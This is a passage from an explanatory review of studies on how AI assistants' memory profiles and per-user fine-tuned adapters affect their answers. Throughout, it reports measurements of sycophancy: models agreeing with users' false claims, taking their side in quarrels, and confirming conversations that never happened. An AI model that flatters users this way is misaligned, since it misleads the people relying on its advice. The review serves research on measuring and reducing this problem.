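A line such as "responds well to encouragement" can also change Ana's answers even if the company does no training and only stores it in her memory profile. How the shared model responds to the line still depends on its earlier training, so whatever it has learned about responding to people who like encouragement will affect her answers too.

### From one chat to the next

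Suppose Ana spends an evening discussing her bakery, and the assistant says that 200 customers a night is too many to expect in a small town. A typical memory system handles the conversation in five steps:

1. A language model reads the chat and extracts short statements about Ana, such as "plans a late-night bakery" and "expects 200 customers a night".
2. The system merges these with earlier statements and may condense them all into a one-paragraph profile.
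3. It stores the result as plain text, or in a database that records dates and links between facts.
4. When Ana writes again, it retrieves the statements that look related to her message.
5. It formats them, usually as a list, and places them before her question with an instruction about how to use them.

Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, describe the summarising as a formula. They split a user's history into chunks, and a model f rewrites the memory M after reading each chunk C:

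M_i = f(C_i, M_(i−1))

The memory holds about 2,000 tokens. The model has to choose what to keep before the user asks the next question, and it cannot recover a detail that it drops. This does little harm when the aim is to guess someone's tastes. A small model that the researchers trained for the task matched answers to users' unstated preferences 55% of the time with the short memory and 53% of the time with the full history of 32,000 tokens. Larger commercial models without that training did so 37–48% of the time. The models did worse when a preference ran against a stereotype, had changed over time or belonged to someone else in the chat. For example, if Ana asks for a translation of a friend's letter about going vegan, the system may record that Ana is vegan.

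ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all remember users across conversations. According to 2025 accounts cited in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT can save memories after any message, while Claude saves them at the end of a session. System prompts extracted by outsiders suggest that the assistants usually skip the retrieval step and insert the same block of memories at the start of every conversation. The products may have changed since then. Jain and colleagues note that the companies reveal little about how they build and use these profiles. The companies also don't offer their memory features through the interfaces that researchers use to test models, so researchers build their own memories or use other companies' systems.

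If the product shows Ana the notes it keeps about her, she can check whether each line is true, but she can't tell from them which parts of the conversation the system left out.

### Profiles of real users

To build memory profiles from real conversations, Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, for whatever they would normally ask an assistant. The students sent about 90 messages each on average. The researchers turned each student's chats into a profile, then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

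The table shows how often each model gave such answers without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the researchers added a student's chats or profile.

| Model | No context | With the student's chats | With the student's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
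| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For Gemini, the estimate implies a rise from about 30% to about 75%. In three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full chats, even though it contained less information about the student. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, but their experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the profile.

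Some of the increase had nothing to do with the students. Unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks also raised the rate of sycophantic answers, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The Llama results are less reliable because the model wrote gibberish after 38% of the students' chats and 55% of the unrelated ones, and the researchers had to exclude these. The automated judge, GPT-4o, also disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on nearly a fifth of the answers they checked.

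Mirroring of political views followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy on ten topics, such as immigration or taxes, with and without a student's chats. Students rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation came to their own politics. On average, adding the chats made no significant difference. Students also judged each model's description of their politics, which was roughly accurate for 45% of students with Claude and 71% with GPT 4.1 Mini. Compared with cases where a model could not infer a student's views, its explanations moved closer to those views when its description was very accurate, by about 0.4 points with Claude and about 0.24 with GPT 4.1 Mini.

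The researchers didn't test political mirroring with memory profiles. A profile that included "volunteers for a conservative candidate" would presumably make the user's politics easy to infer, so the results for chats may understate how much mirroring a profile would cause.

### Whose profile it is

Jain and colleagues found that how often models took a student's side didn't depend significantly on the student's gender or politics, or on how well the model understood the student's personality. They concluded that the presence and type of context mattered more than the information in it. But they never gave a model the profile of anyone other than the student it was advising, so they couldn't test whether a stranger's profile would have had the same effect.

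Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with the 14 models and the agreement-seeking messages from their comparison of models. The 3,298 messages came from 953 invented people. Without any context, the models agreed inappropriately in about 22% of answers on average. The researchers then placed different material before the same messages.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
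|---|---|
| The person's own profile, one paragraph long | +6.97 |
| That profile, then 32,000 tokens of the person's chats | +3.53 |
| That profile, then 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding | +2.42 |
| Personal chats without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | little change |
| Maths, science and coding only | −1.45 |

A stranger's profile barely changed agreement and long technical text slightly reduced it, so neither the presence of a profile nor the extra text explains the 7-point rise. The models seem to have agreed more because the profile matched the person making the claim. Chats had a weaker effect that did not depend on a match, since another person's personal chats also raised agreement.

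The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was almost the same when the user's claim had serious consequences (6.99 points) as when the stakes were moderate (6.94).

Using a person's own chat history raised inappropriate agreement from 14.0% to 16.8% with users who invited criticism, but left it at about 34% with users who sounded defensive or eager for validation.

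The profile's effect fell by about half or more when a long conversation separated it from the question. If an assistant inserts its notes at the start of each chat, they may influence its answers less as the chat grows.

The 7-point average is much smaller than the 45 points that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the two studies tested different things. Jain and colleagues asked only about quarrels in which the user was at fault, and counted every answer that didn't suggest the user was at fault. Bhattacharjee's team used many kinds of claims and averaged over several models, some of them very resistant. The instruction to personalise may also explain part of the gap.

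### What extraction leaves out

Companies sell memory systems that other developers can add to their own assistants. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, to find out which step of the pipeline makes a model more sycophantic. They used 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people largely agree about the right choice. For each one, a language model invented a plausible misconception, and a simulated user expressed it in a short chat with an assistant. The model being tested then received the original question with either the full chat or a memory system's notes on it.

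The test measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep's notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS's notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0's notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |

GPT-5.2 was given the same misconception in every row, but on moral dilemmas it adopted the misconception about seven times as often from Mem0's notes as from the full chat. The pattern held for the other four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate, for example, rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medical questions, perhaps because the models were more confident of the answers.

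Mem0 reduced each chat about a moral dilemma to an average of 1.3 statements, or 47 tokens, mostly about what the user thought. To test whether this caused the sycophancy, Bensal and colleagues varied how the assistant and the user behaved in the original chat. When the assistant criticised the user's mistaken view instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that Zep's notes kept some of the criticism. Mem0 discarded the assistant's objections, and its rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. When the user accepted the criticism and changed their mind, Mem0 stored the new opinion and its rate fell to 6.9%.

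In Ana's case, the note would read "expects 200 customers a night" and leave out the assistant's doubts. When she asks about a loan next month, the model would treat the forecast as a fact about her business.

Extraction isn't the only cause. The researchers also swapped the notes and the full chat between different prompts, including a bare minimum of wording and the wording normally used to introduce memories. The rates on moral dilemmas separate the two effects:

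| | Minimal wording | Wording used for memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the chat with notes added 15 points with the minimal wording and 10 with the memory wording. Introducing the text as memories added 9 points when the text was the chat and 4 when it was the notes. Extracting notes therefore does more damage than introducing the text as memories, but the wording matters too, which fits what Jain and colleagues suspected about their personalising instruction.

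Shortening a chat doesn't have to cause the problem. When another model summarized the chats, the rate of sycophancy on moral dilemmas averaged 57% of the rate with extracted notes, and it didn't rise steadily as the summaries got shorter. Replacing Mem0's extraction with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%. The summaries were about as short as ordinary memory notes and did slightly better than Mem0 on a separate recall test (75.7% against 73.6%).

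Bensal and colleagues don't recommend replacing extraction with summaries in real products yet, because their version has no way to reconcile new chats with old summaries. They also tried a cruder fix, labelling the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would extract them. This halved sycophancy to 20.3%, but the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user.

A memory system can also help when the user is right. When the model first answered a moral dilemma wrongly and the user had stated the right answer, the model switched to that answer about 87% of the time with notes from Mem0 and MemOS, compared with 72% with the full chat. These systems gave the user's belief more influence whether or not it was true.

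The study shows what can happen when a system stores a false belief, but it does not measure how often real memories contain one, because every test chat with a mistaken user included a misconception by design. The chats were invented, though most human raters found them at least partly realistic. Each user had only one short conversation, so the systems had almost nothing to choose from during retrieval.

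### Using a memory when nothing calls for it

Retrieval matters more once a system has accumulated months of notes. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OP-Bench* with 1,700 questions based on long dialogue histories from 20 users. They ran six models without memory and with four memory systems, and measured three kinds of failure: irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. They divided irrelevance and sycophancy into subtypes. The table gives an invented example of each failure and GPT-4o mini's scores, where 100 is best.

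| Failure | Example | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reference | Ana asks how tides work, and the answer mentions her bakery | 99.9 | 38–78 |
| Misleading resemblance | She asks about a novel set in a bakery, and the answer discusses hers | 99.6 | 37–59 |
| Repetition | She gets nearly the same answer to different questions about baking | 71.9 | 54–63 |
| Agreement with a false fact | She says that yeast is an animal, and the answer accepts it | 81.0 | 38–44 |
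| Taking the user's side on values | She describes a quarrel, and the answer supports her regardless | 83.4 | 43–51 |
| Confirming an invented memory | She refers to a chat that never happened, and the answer plays along | 68.5 | 22–27 |

Across all the models, average scores fell by 26% to 61% when the researchers added a memory system. When a question had nothing to do with a user's history, the systems still retrieved many notes. The models gave each token of the notes more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Attention here is a number that sets how much a model draws on each part of its input, so it is only indirect evidence of why an answer went wrong.

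The systems that summarised users most elaborately tended to show the worst overuse, and Hu and colleagues argue that better memory can make this problem worse. With GPT-4o mini, MemOS scored 78% on a separate recall test and 42 on the new benchmark, where lower scores mean more overuse. A simple search of past chats scored 49% and 56. But poor recall doesn't guarantee less overuse, since Mem0 recalled only 6% in the same setting and scored 46. The histories are also somewhat artificial, because the researchers took conversations between two people and recast one speaker as the assistant.

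Pulipaka and colleagues tested the simpler design that they believe most assistants use, which puts every stored memory into the system prompt. Each of their 500 tests pairs a question with 4 to 16 memories. Of these, 200 test for cross-domain leakage, in which a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another. In another 200, the question has an objective answer that conflicts with something the user believes or wants to hear. In the remaining 100, a good answer needs the memories.

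| Model | Leakage failures | Sycophancy failures | Failures to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

These figures are far higher than anyone should expect in daily use. The researchers used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then checked the most effective ones on further models. They also had each model answer each leakage and sycophancy question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. If the answers failed independently, a 97% failure rate would mean that about 69% of individual answers were bad, and GPT-5.2's 59% would mean about 26%. Pulipaka and colleagues argue that their sycophancy tests approximate the risk in real use, but that is hard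 to accept because the questions were chosen partly because models failed them.

The comparisons between conditions are more useful. Randomly swapping memories between the leakage tests cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12, so most failures depended on the pairing of a particular memory with a particular question. The worst pairing was a memory about the user's education with a question about health. Retrieving only memories that closely resembled the question reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% at the strictest setting, but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. GPT-4o showed a similar trade-off without any filter, rarely leaking memories but ignoring about half of the useful ones. Deciding when to use a profile at all is therefore a possible remedy, but a crude filter discards most of the benefit.

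### Advisers and debating partners

These studies all treat memory as a source of agreement. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found that memory can also make a model more willing to disagree. Kelley and Riedl gave nine models a description of an invented user with random traits such as age, job and personality, and no instruction about how to use it. Another model compared each personalised answer with one written without the description. If the description made no difference, the personalised answer should show more of any given quality about 50% of the time.

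| Situation | More emotional validation | More hedging | Less independent in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% accepted the user's framing more |
| Quarrels where the user was at fault | 64% | 68% | 51% accepted the user's framing more |
| Debates | not measured | not measured | 70% were more open to the user's position |

Personalised advice was warmer and less direct, but it more often challenged users' descriptions of their problems. Kelley and Riedl think the model's role explains the difference. An adviser can use information about someone to suggest another explanation of the problem. If Ana asks how to find braver investors, for example, a model with information about her dislike of paperwork may ask whether she has a written plan. In a debate with an equal, the same information may lead the model to look for common ground.

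The result for advice needs some caution because the comparison measures whether an answer challenged the user's framing, not whether the challenge was justified. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so an answer could blame the problem on an unrelated personality trait and still count as independent.

In the debates, the model defended a position and the user replied only "I strongly agree with your argument" or "I strongly disagree with your argument". In tests on one model, Qwen3 235B, basic facts such as the user's age and employment were enough to make the model more open to the user, while neutral text with no personal relevance had no effect. The same model also defended its position over ten rounds against an opponent that kept disagreeing. Knowing who the opponent was did not make the model give in significantly more often, but it gave in more when the opponent also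 argued from personal experience. This may be sycophancy, or the model may have treated the experiences as evidence.

The quarrels came from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, but the two studies seem to conflict. Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation did not change how models assigned blame (50.3%), while Jain and colleagues found large increases in answers that blamed no one. The profiles may explain the difference. Jain's team summarised what each student had said and told the model to personalise its answers, whereas Kelley and Riedl's randomly generated descriptions resemble the stranger's profile that had little effect in the Meta experiment.

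### Does memory make assistants more sycophantic overall?

OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could tell from real use whether memory makes a model more sycophantic. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, Willison (2025) wrote that he had been very suspicious of ChatGPT's new memory feature. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

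That statement deserves some weight because the company, unlike outsiders, can see how memory affects real conversations. But it gave no figures, and it had no release test for sycophancy at the time, so it might not have noticed a broad increase of a few points. The statement was also about the models and memory features of early 2025.

Newer models aren't consistently safer. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in Jain's experiment, and Claude 4.6 Opus showed almost none in Meta's. GPT-5.2 had the lowest sycophancy rate in Pulipaka's tests, yet it adopted the user's mistaken moral view 41% of the time when it received Mem0's notes. A company can't rely on results from one kind of memory if its product uses another.

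The experiments may also overstate the effect of ordinary memories. Invented personas have profiles that bear directly on the question, while a real profile may consist of a dietary preference, an unfinished work project and a holiday two years ago. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often memory causes undeserved agreement in real products. Jain and colleagues used real people's chats, but they studied only 38 students and made the profile themselves.

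A provider could measure the effect by switching memory off for a random group of consenting users and comparing how often the assistant wrongly agrees with them and with everyone else. No provider of a major assistant appears to have published such a test.

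## Separate fine-tuned weights for each user

A user adapter, unlike a memory profile, changes how the model computes every answer Ana gets, even those to questions unrelated to her notes.

### A small correction to a frozen model

Most user adapters rely on a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights. If W is one of these grids, LoRA replaces it with

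W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. Training changes only A and B, while W stays frozen. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be.

Llama-2-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, has many grids of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights each. At rank 8, B and A hold 4,096 × 8 numbers each, which makes 65,536 together, or 0.4% of W. If a company adapts two such grids in each of the model's 32 layers, one user's adapter contains

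64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 numbers

At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 8.39 MB. Adapters for a million users would take up 8.39 TB, about 600 times the size of the shared model. That would fit on one large hard drive, but adapters for 500 million users would take up about 4,200 TB, and larger models need larger adapters. A memory profile of 2,000 tokens takes up roughly 8 KB, a thousandth of the adapter's size.

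Loading an adapter is fairly simple. Multiplying a list x by the adapted grid gives Wx + B(Ax). W is the same for every user, so one copy of the shared model can serve many people at once, and the server fetches only the A and B of whoever is writing. Training is harder to share because the company has to fit each person's adapter separately.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues proposed this design in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). They called it OPPU, short for "One PEFT Per User". PEFT is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA. OPPU fits a LoRA adapter to each user's history and can combine it with retrieved records or a text profile. An earlier method along these lines, UserAdapter (2021), learned a short list of numbers for each user and placed it before the model's input. *A Survey of Personalized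 Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such designs need a lot of computing and storage, and that separate personal models can't easily learn from one another.

Researchers who use OPPU usually train the shared model on other people's examples first, so that it learns the task itself, such as choosing one of 15 tags for a film. They then fit the personal adapter, so any further improvement should come from the user's own data.

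### How much of an adapter is personal?

Different users' adapters could still contain much the same information. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined OPPU adapters trained on LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past behaviour, such as the tags they gave films and the titles of their papers.

They first looked at the directions in which each adapter pushes a layer's output. They found the 32 strongest directions, out of 4,096, for one group of users. Those directions accounted for 54–68% of the changes made by other users' adapters, compared with 0.8% for random directions. More than half of each adapter therefore repeated something that a company could store once. Much of the overlap probably came from learning the same task, because adapters trained on random groupings of the data also shared many directions. Directions from real users covered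 14 to 21 percentage points more than directions from the random groupings.

The second test measured whether the same shared directions keep helping the same person. For film tags, agreement about which directions helped most was 0.145 between questions from the same user and 0.008 between questions from different users, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For news categories, the figures were 0.400 and 0.059. People do differ in consistent ways, but a fixed adapter applies the same correction to all of a user's questions, and differences between those questions accounted for 83% of the variation in the film task and 61% in the news task.

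Sui and colleagues computed a correction from each user's history and found that it pointed in the right direction for that user's new questions, more so than corrections from other people's histories. When they restricted the correction to eight shared dimensions per layer, it kept only 35% of the benefit for films and 29% for news.

LINEUP, a system based on these findings, has a bank of 32 small adapters trained on many users together. It uses a user's history to select the relevant adapters and each new question to determine how to mix four of them. Each user also gets eight trained numbers, which control a further shared correction.

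| Method | Film tags, accuracy | News categories, accuracy | Product ratings, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model trained on the task | 47.0% | 78.3% | 0.221 |
| Same model with a retrieved record | 55.2% | 81.7% | 0.216 |
| OPPU adapter | 61.9% | 80.1% | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 64.5% | 82.2% | 0.152 |

LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures across six tasks. The eight numbers take 16 bytes per user, so a million users would need 16 MB plus 151 MB for the shared parts. But the numbers added little to its performance. Without them, LINEUP still scored 63.4% on film tags, better than the private adapters. When adapters were picked from the bank at random instead of using the person's history, the score fell to 49.7%. Most of the personal information is therefore in the choice of shared adapters. The system needs the user's history to make that choice, and the 16 bytes do not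 include it.

This is good evidence that a full private adapter is wasteful when each person has supplied little data. Users in the film task had an average of 56 records, which is not much for fitting 4 million numbers. The results are weaker evidence that private weights have nothing to add for someone with years of conversations. Sui and colleagues tested one fairly old model on about 100 people per task, and the rating task had only 112 test questions.

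LINEUP also mixes personal and pooled learning, because its bank of adapters comes from many people's data. If some of those people liked flattery, a shared adapter could learn to flatter and then be used for anyone with a similar history. The researchers mention bias and manipulation in users' histories as a concern but didn't test for this.

### Keeping an adapter up to date

An adapter trained only once doesn't adjust as its user changes. The simplest solution is to retrain it on the user's whole history whenever new conversations arrive, but each round takes longer than the last.

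Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *WASP*, avoid retraining by using a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. They train it once on many users. For each new user, it keeps a fixed-size set of numbers that represents the person's preferences so far. When a new batch of records arrives, the hypernetwork reads the batch, revises these numbers and converts them into a fresh LoRA adapter. Before each revision, it mixes the stored numbers Z with the starting values Z_0 that every user begins with:

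(1 − Λ) × Z_0 + Λ × Z

The learned gate Λ controls how much of the past carries over. WASP can also wait to update until a running total reaches a threshold, rather than updating after every batch. For each batch, it measures how much worse the personal adapter predicts the new records than the shared model does and adds the difference to the total, which never falls below zero. With a threshold of 0.25 and differences of 0.10, −0.05, 0.15 and 0.10, the running total is 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30, so the fourth batch triggers an update.

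On three classification tasks, WASP averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for OPPU, 57.3% for text profiles combined with retrieved records, and 52.6% for retrieval alone. The gap almost disappeared on writing tasks, which were scored by overlap with the words the person actually wrote. On these, WASP scored 0.370, OPPU 0.360, and both the profile and retrieval methods 0.354. For users who differed most from those in training, putting each user's full history in the model's input scored higher than WASP on writing (0.378 against 0.369).

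In a separate test, WASP processed users' reviews and paper abstracts in date order. Its word-overlap score on reviews was 0.336, compared with 0.326 for an OPPU adapter retrained at each step and 0.279 without personalisation. After 20,000 tokens of history, retraining the OPPU adapter took over 100 times as much computation per update as WASP. WASP doesn't save storage, since it keeps 8.7 MB per user.

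Xie and colleagues also tested WASP with another person's history instead of the user's own. In 58% of cases, WASP did at least as well with the user's own history as it did both with the other person's and with none. That was slightly better than any competing method, but the adapters often gained nothing from having the right person's history.

To test what happens when someone's preferences reverse, the researchers built artificial users from film ratings. Each user liked or disliked four genres, and a second batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and left the rest out. WASP predicted all of the reversed preferences correctly and 99.7% of the unmentioned ones. An OPPU adapter retrained on both batches got only 51% of the reversed preferences right, about the same as guessing, presumably because the old and new ratings contradicted each other. The test gave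 WASP an advantage, since it had been trained on 96,000 similar examples with clearly stated likes and dislikes, and real changes of taste are seldom so clear.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, keep training each user's adapter but choose carefully what it learns from. Their method scores each new record as

(log p_shared − log p_adapter) + α × log p_shared

where p_shared and p_adapter measure how likely the shared model and the personalised model consider the user's text. The first part is high when the adapter predicts the text worse than the shared model, which suggests that the user has changed. The second part lowers the score of gibberish, which no model predicts well. Suppose α is 0.1 and the shared model gives two reviews a log-likelihood of −2.0. If the adapter gives the first −2.6 and the second −1.5, they score 0.4 and −0.7. The first is more useful for training because the adapter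 has already learned what is in the second.

After each update, SPRInG stores the records that the adapter still predicts badly. When the user asks for something similar, it retrieves those records and blends the answers the model would give with and without them. In review writing, Kim and Kim report that SPRInG scored 18% higher than ordinary retrieval on word overlap. They also report that it consistently outperformed the other methods, including text profiles. Choosing records by score instead of training on all of them gained 8%, and adding the stored records gained up to 23% over the adapter alone. The weights captured general habits but missed details that the user's own text could supply.

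### Learning from the next message

These methods learn from things people wrote or rated themselves. An assistant usually has its own answers and the user's reactions to them instead. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's follow-up message directly into a training signal, without ratings or a reward model.

Suppose the assistant drafts an email that begins "Hey", and the user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone." The method gives the original request to the same model again, this time with the user's reply as a hint. It doesn't need to write a new email. It checks how likely the hinted model considers each word of the old one and computes

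signal for a word = log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without it)

If the hint lowers the probability of "Hey" from 20% to 2%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar situations. Words that become more likely with the hint get a positive signal. If the user changes the subject and asks for 27 times 4, the hint barely affects the email's probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

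To test personalisation, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on summaries for a simulated user who wanted concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. A larger model played the user and judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. The paper doesn't describe a separate adapter for each user, but a product would need something like one to keep one user's training from affecting others.

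After 250 interactions, the researchers reversed the user's preference, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model quickly dropped the old style and adopted the new one. In another experiment, they introduced three compatible preferences, such as avoiding emojis and leaving out praise like "Good question," one after another over 1,500 interactions. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones.

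The feedback was unusually clean because the researchers told the simulated user to comment only on how well the answer matched its preferences. Real people often rephrase a request or leave without explaining what was wrong. Fine-tuning also had only a limited advantage over text, since the fine-tuned model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model with the user's preferences written in its input. If a short note describes a preference accurately, a memory profile may achieve nearly the same result without training.

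### Forgetting and drift

A model that keeps learning can lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, measured this in three models small enough to run on a laptop. To simulate a user's changing needs, they trained one adapter for each model on three tasks in turn: classifying statements about interest rates, answering school science questions and solving arithmetic problems. They used 500 examples per task and tested the model on all three tasks after training on each one.

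| Model | Before training | After interest rates | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% |

Gemma lost 24 percentage points on interest-rate statements when it learned science, and finished worse overall than it started. Qwen kept most of what it learned. Arithmetic training lowered arithmetic scores, from 34% to 14% for Gemma and from 44% to 24% for Llama. The training examples contained only final answers, so the models may have stopped working through the steps, though the researchers didn't test this.

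Paula and colleagues also measured drift, meaning how far the model's next-word probabilities had moved from the original model's on a fixed set of questions. After the first stage, Gemma's average score had risen, but its drift was already more than six times that of the other two models. Drift can therefore give early warning of a problem that the average score hides, but it is not a reliable predictor. The correlation between drift and accuracy was −0.85 when the models learned the tasks in the original order, but only −0.29 when they learned them in reverse.

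This result can be reconciled with the 1,500 interactions in which a model forgot nothing. Avoiding emojis and skipping praise are compatible habits, so a model can learn both without changing much else. Moving from science to arithmetic is a bigger change, and Paula's team deliberately used no safeguards against forgetting, such as SPRInG's stored records. WASP avoids repeated training on each user and stayed stable over its test histories, which had at most 16 scored batches. These studies cover much less time than the years someone might use an assistant.

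### Flattery in personal weights

None of these adapter studies measured whether personal weights make a model agree with false claims more often, and their main tests couldn't have detected it. The LaMP tests and their longer writing versions score a model on how well it predicts what a person would choose or write. If Ana has written that small-town bakeries always succeed, a model scores well by writing the same thing in her next review. This is reasonable when she wants a draft in her own voice, but not when she wants advice.

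The tests of follow-up messages have the same gap. The judge had instructions to consider only style, tone, formatting, length and complexity, not factual correctness. If a user likes short, casual answers and the trained model leaves out a warning about a loan, the judge could count the omission as an improvement.

The method doesn't make this distinction either. Suppose the assistant tells Ana that 200 customers a night is too many, and she replies, "I need support, not doubts." With her reply as a hint, the probability of the words "too many" might fall from 40% to 10%. The signal is about −1.4, and training makes the doubt less likely next time, although nobody has checked the forecast. If she had replied that another baker confirmed the doubt, training would have reinforced it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method raises the user's own hidden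 reward, which for some people includes being told they are right. They acknowledge that follow-ups can reward misleading answers and that their method can't tell harmless feedback from manipulation. They suggest adding principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets feedback.

An adapter trained only on Ana's feedback may learn harmful behaviour if she rewards it, because no other raters can outvote her, as they could in a pooled update. Williams and colleagues found that a shared model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds when every simulated user rewarded it. An adapter for one such user is trained under similar conditions, and it needs no cues to work out whom to flatter. But most people don't reward only harmful answers, and an adapter may learn from far less feedback than the model in that experiment did.

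Two results suggest otherwise, though neither tests this directly. When Kleine Buening and colleagues used their method for a pooled update, training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, barely changed (36.6% before and 36.5% after). However, TruthfulQA does not include a user who insists on the misconception, and the training used conversations from many people. In the second result, the simulated user who disliked empty praise received less of it, so personal training can reduce flattery when someone objects to it, but people who enjoy flattery are most at risk.

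Researchers could repeat the test that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used for memory profiles, this time with an adapter trained on each user's feedback. Each user would make the same mistaken claims to the model with their own adapter, with a stranger's and with none. If only the user's own adapter made the model agree more often, its weights would have learned to agree with that person in particular. If both adapters did, the cause would be the training method.

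A company would also need to repeat such checks after every update, since each one produces new weights that its release tests never covered. Asking each of a million adapters 100 questions would take 100 million answers per round, while testing a random sample of 3,000 would take only 300,000. If 2% of adapters had become strongly sycophantic, the sample would contain about 60 of them. That would be enough to reveal the problem, but not to identify the roughly 19,940 other affected users.

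## Echo chambers over repeated rounds of feedback

The experiments on profiles and adapters either kept users' opinions fixed or changed them on a schedule set by the researchers. Real people may also change their minds because of what an assistant tells them. If their later ratings reflect the change, the assistant's answers and the person's opinions can keep influencing each other for as long as the person uses the product.

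This feedback loop can form between a model and one person, through a profile or an adapter, or between a model and a company's whole audience, through a pooled update. People can also move to a company whose answers suit them better. If everyone used one model, the loop would include everyone.

### A small model of the loop

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Ana thinks that borrowing against a house is a sensible way to start a business, and Ben, another invented user, thinks that nobody should do it. On a scale where 0 is neutral and larger numbers in either direction are firmer views, Ana's view x is +1 and Ben's is −1. The assistant's answer z starts at 0. In each round, feedback moves the answer by a share η of the distance to the user's view, while the company's other training goals pull it back towards neutral by a share λ:

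new z = z + η(x − z) − λz

The answer stops moving when the two pulls balance, which happens at

z = ηx / (η + λ)

With η = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, Ana's answer reaches 0.20 after one round, 0.55 after five and 0.65 after ten, and it settles at 0.67. Ben's answer settles at −0.67, so their answers to the same question end up 1.33 apart. If the company instead trains one model on both users' feedback, both get an answer of 0, the average of their views.

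The answer Ana gets always stays closer to neutral than her starting view, so this loop cannot make her more extreme unless the answers also affect what she thinks. The table follows her for 20 rounds under three assumptions. Ben's view is always the exact opposite of hers, so the pooled answer stays at 0.

| How Ana responds in each round | Her answer, trained on her alone | Her view, trained on her alone | Her view, pooled model |
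|---|---|---|---|
| Her view doesn't change | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Her view moves 5% of the way to the answer | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Her view grows by 5% of the answer's value | 1.01 | 1.66 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the assistant repeats a weaker version of Ana's opinion and gradually moderates her, though less than a neutral answer would. In the third row, the assistant's agreement makes her more confident in her opinion, which in turn makes its answers firmer. After 20 rounds, those answers are as firm as Ana's opinion was at the start. Which row is most realistic depends on how people react to an assistant that agrees with them.

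### When companies attract different audiences

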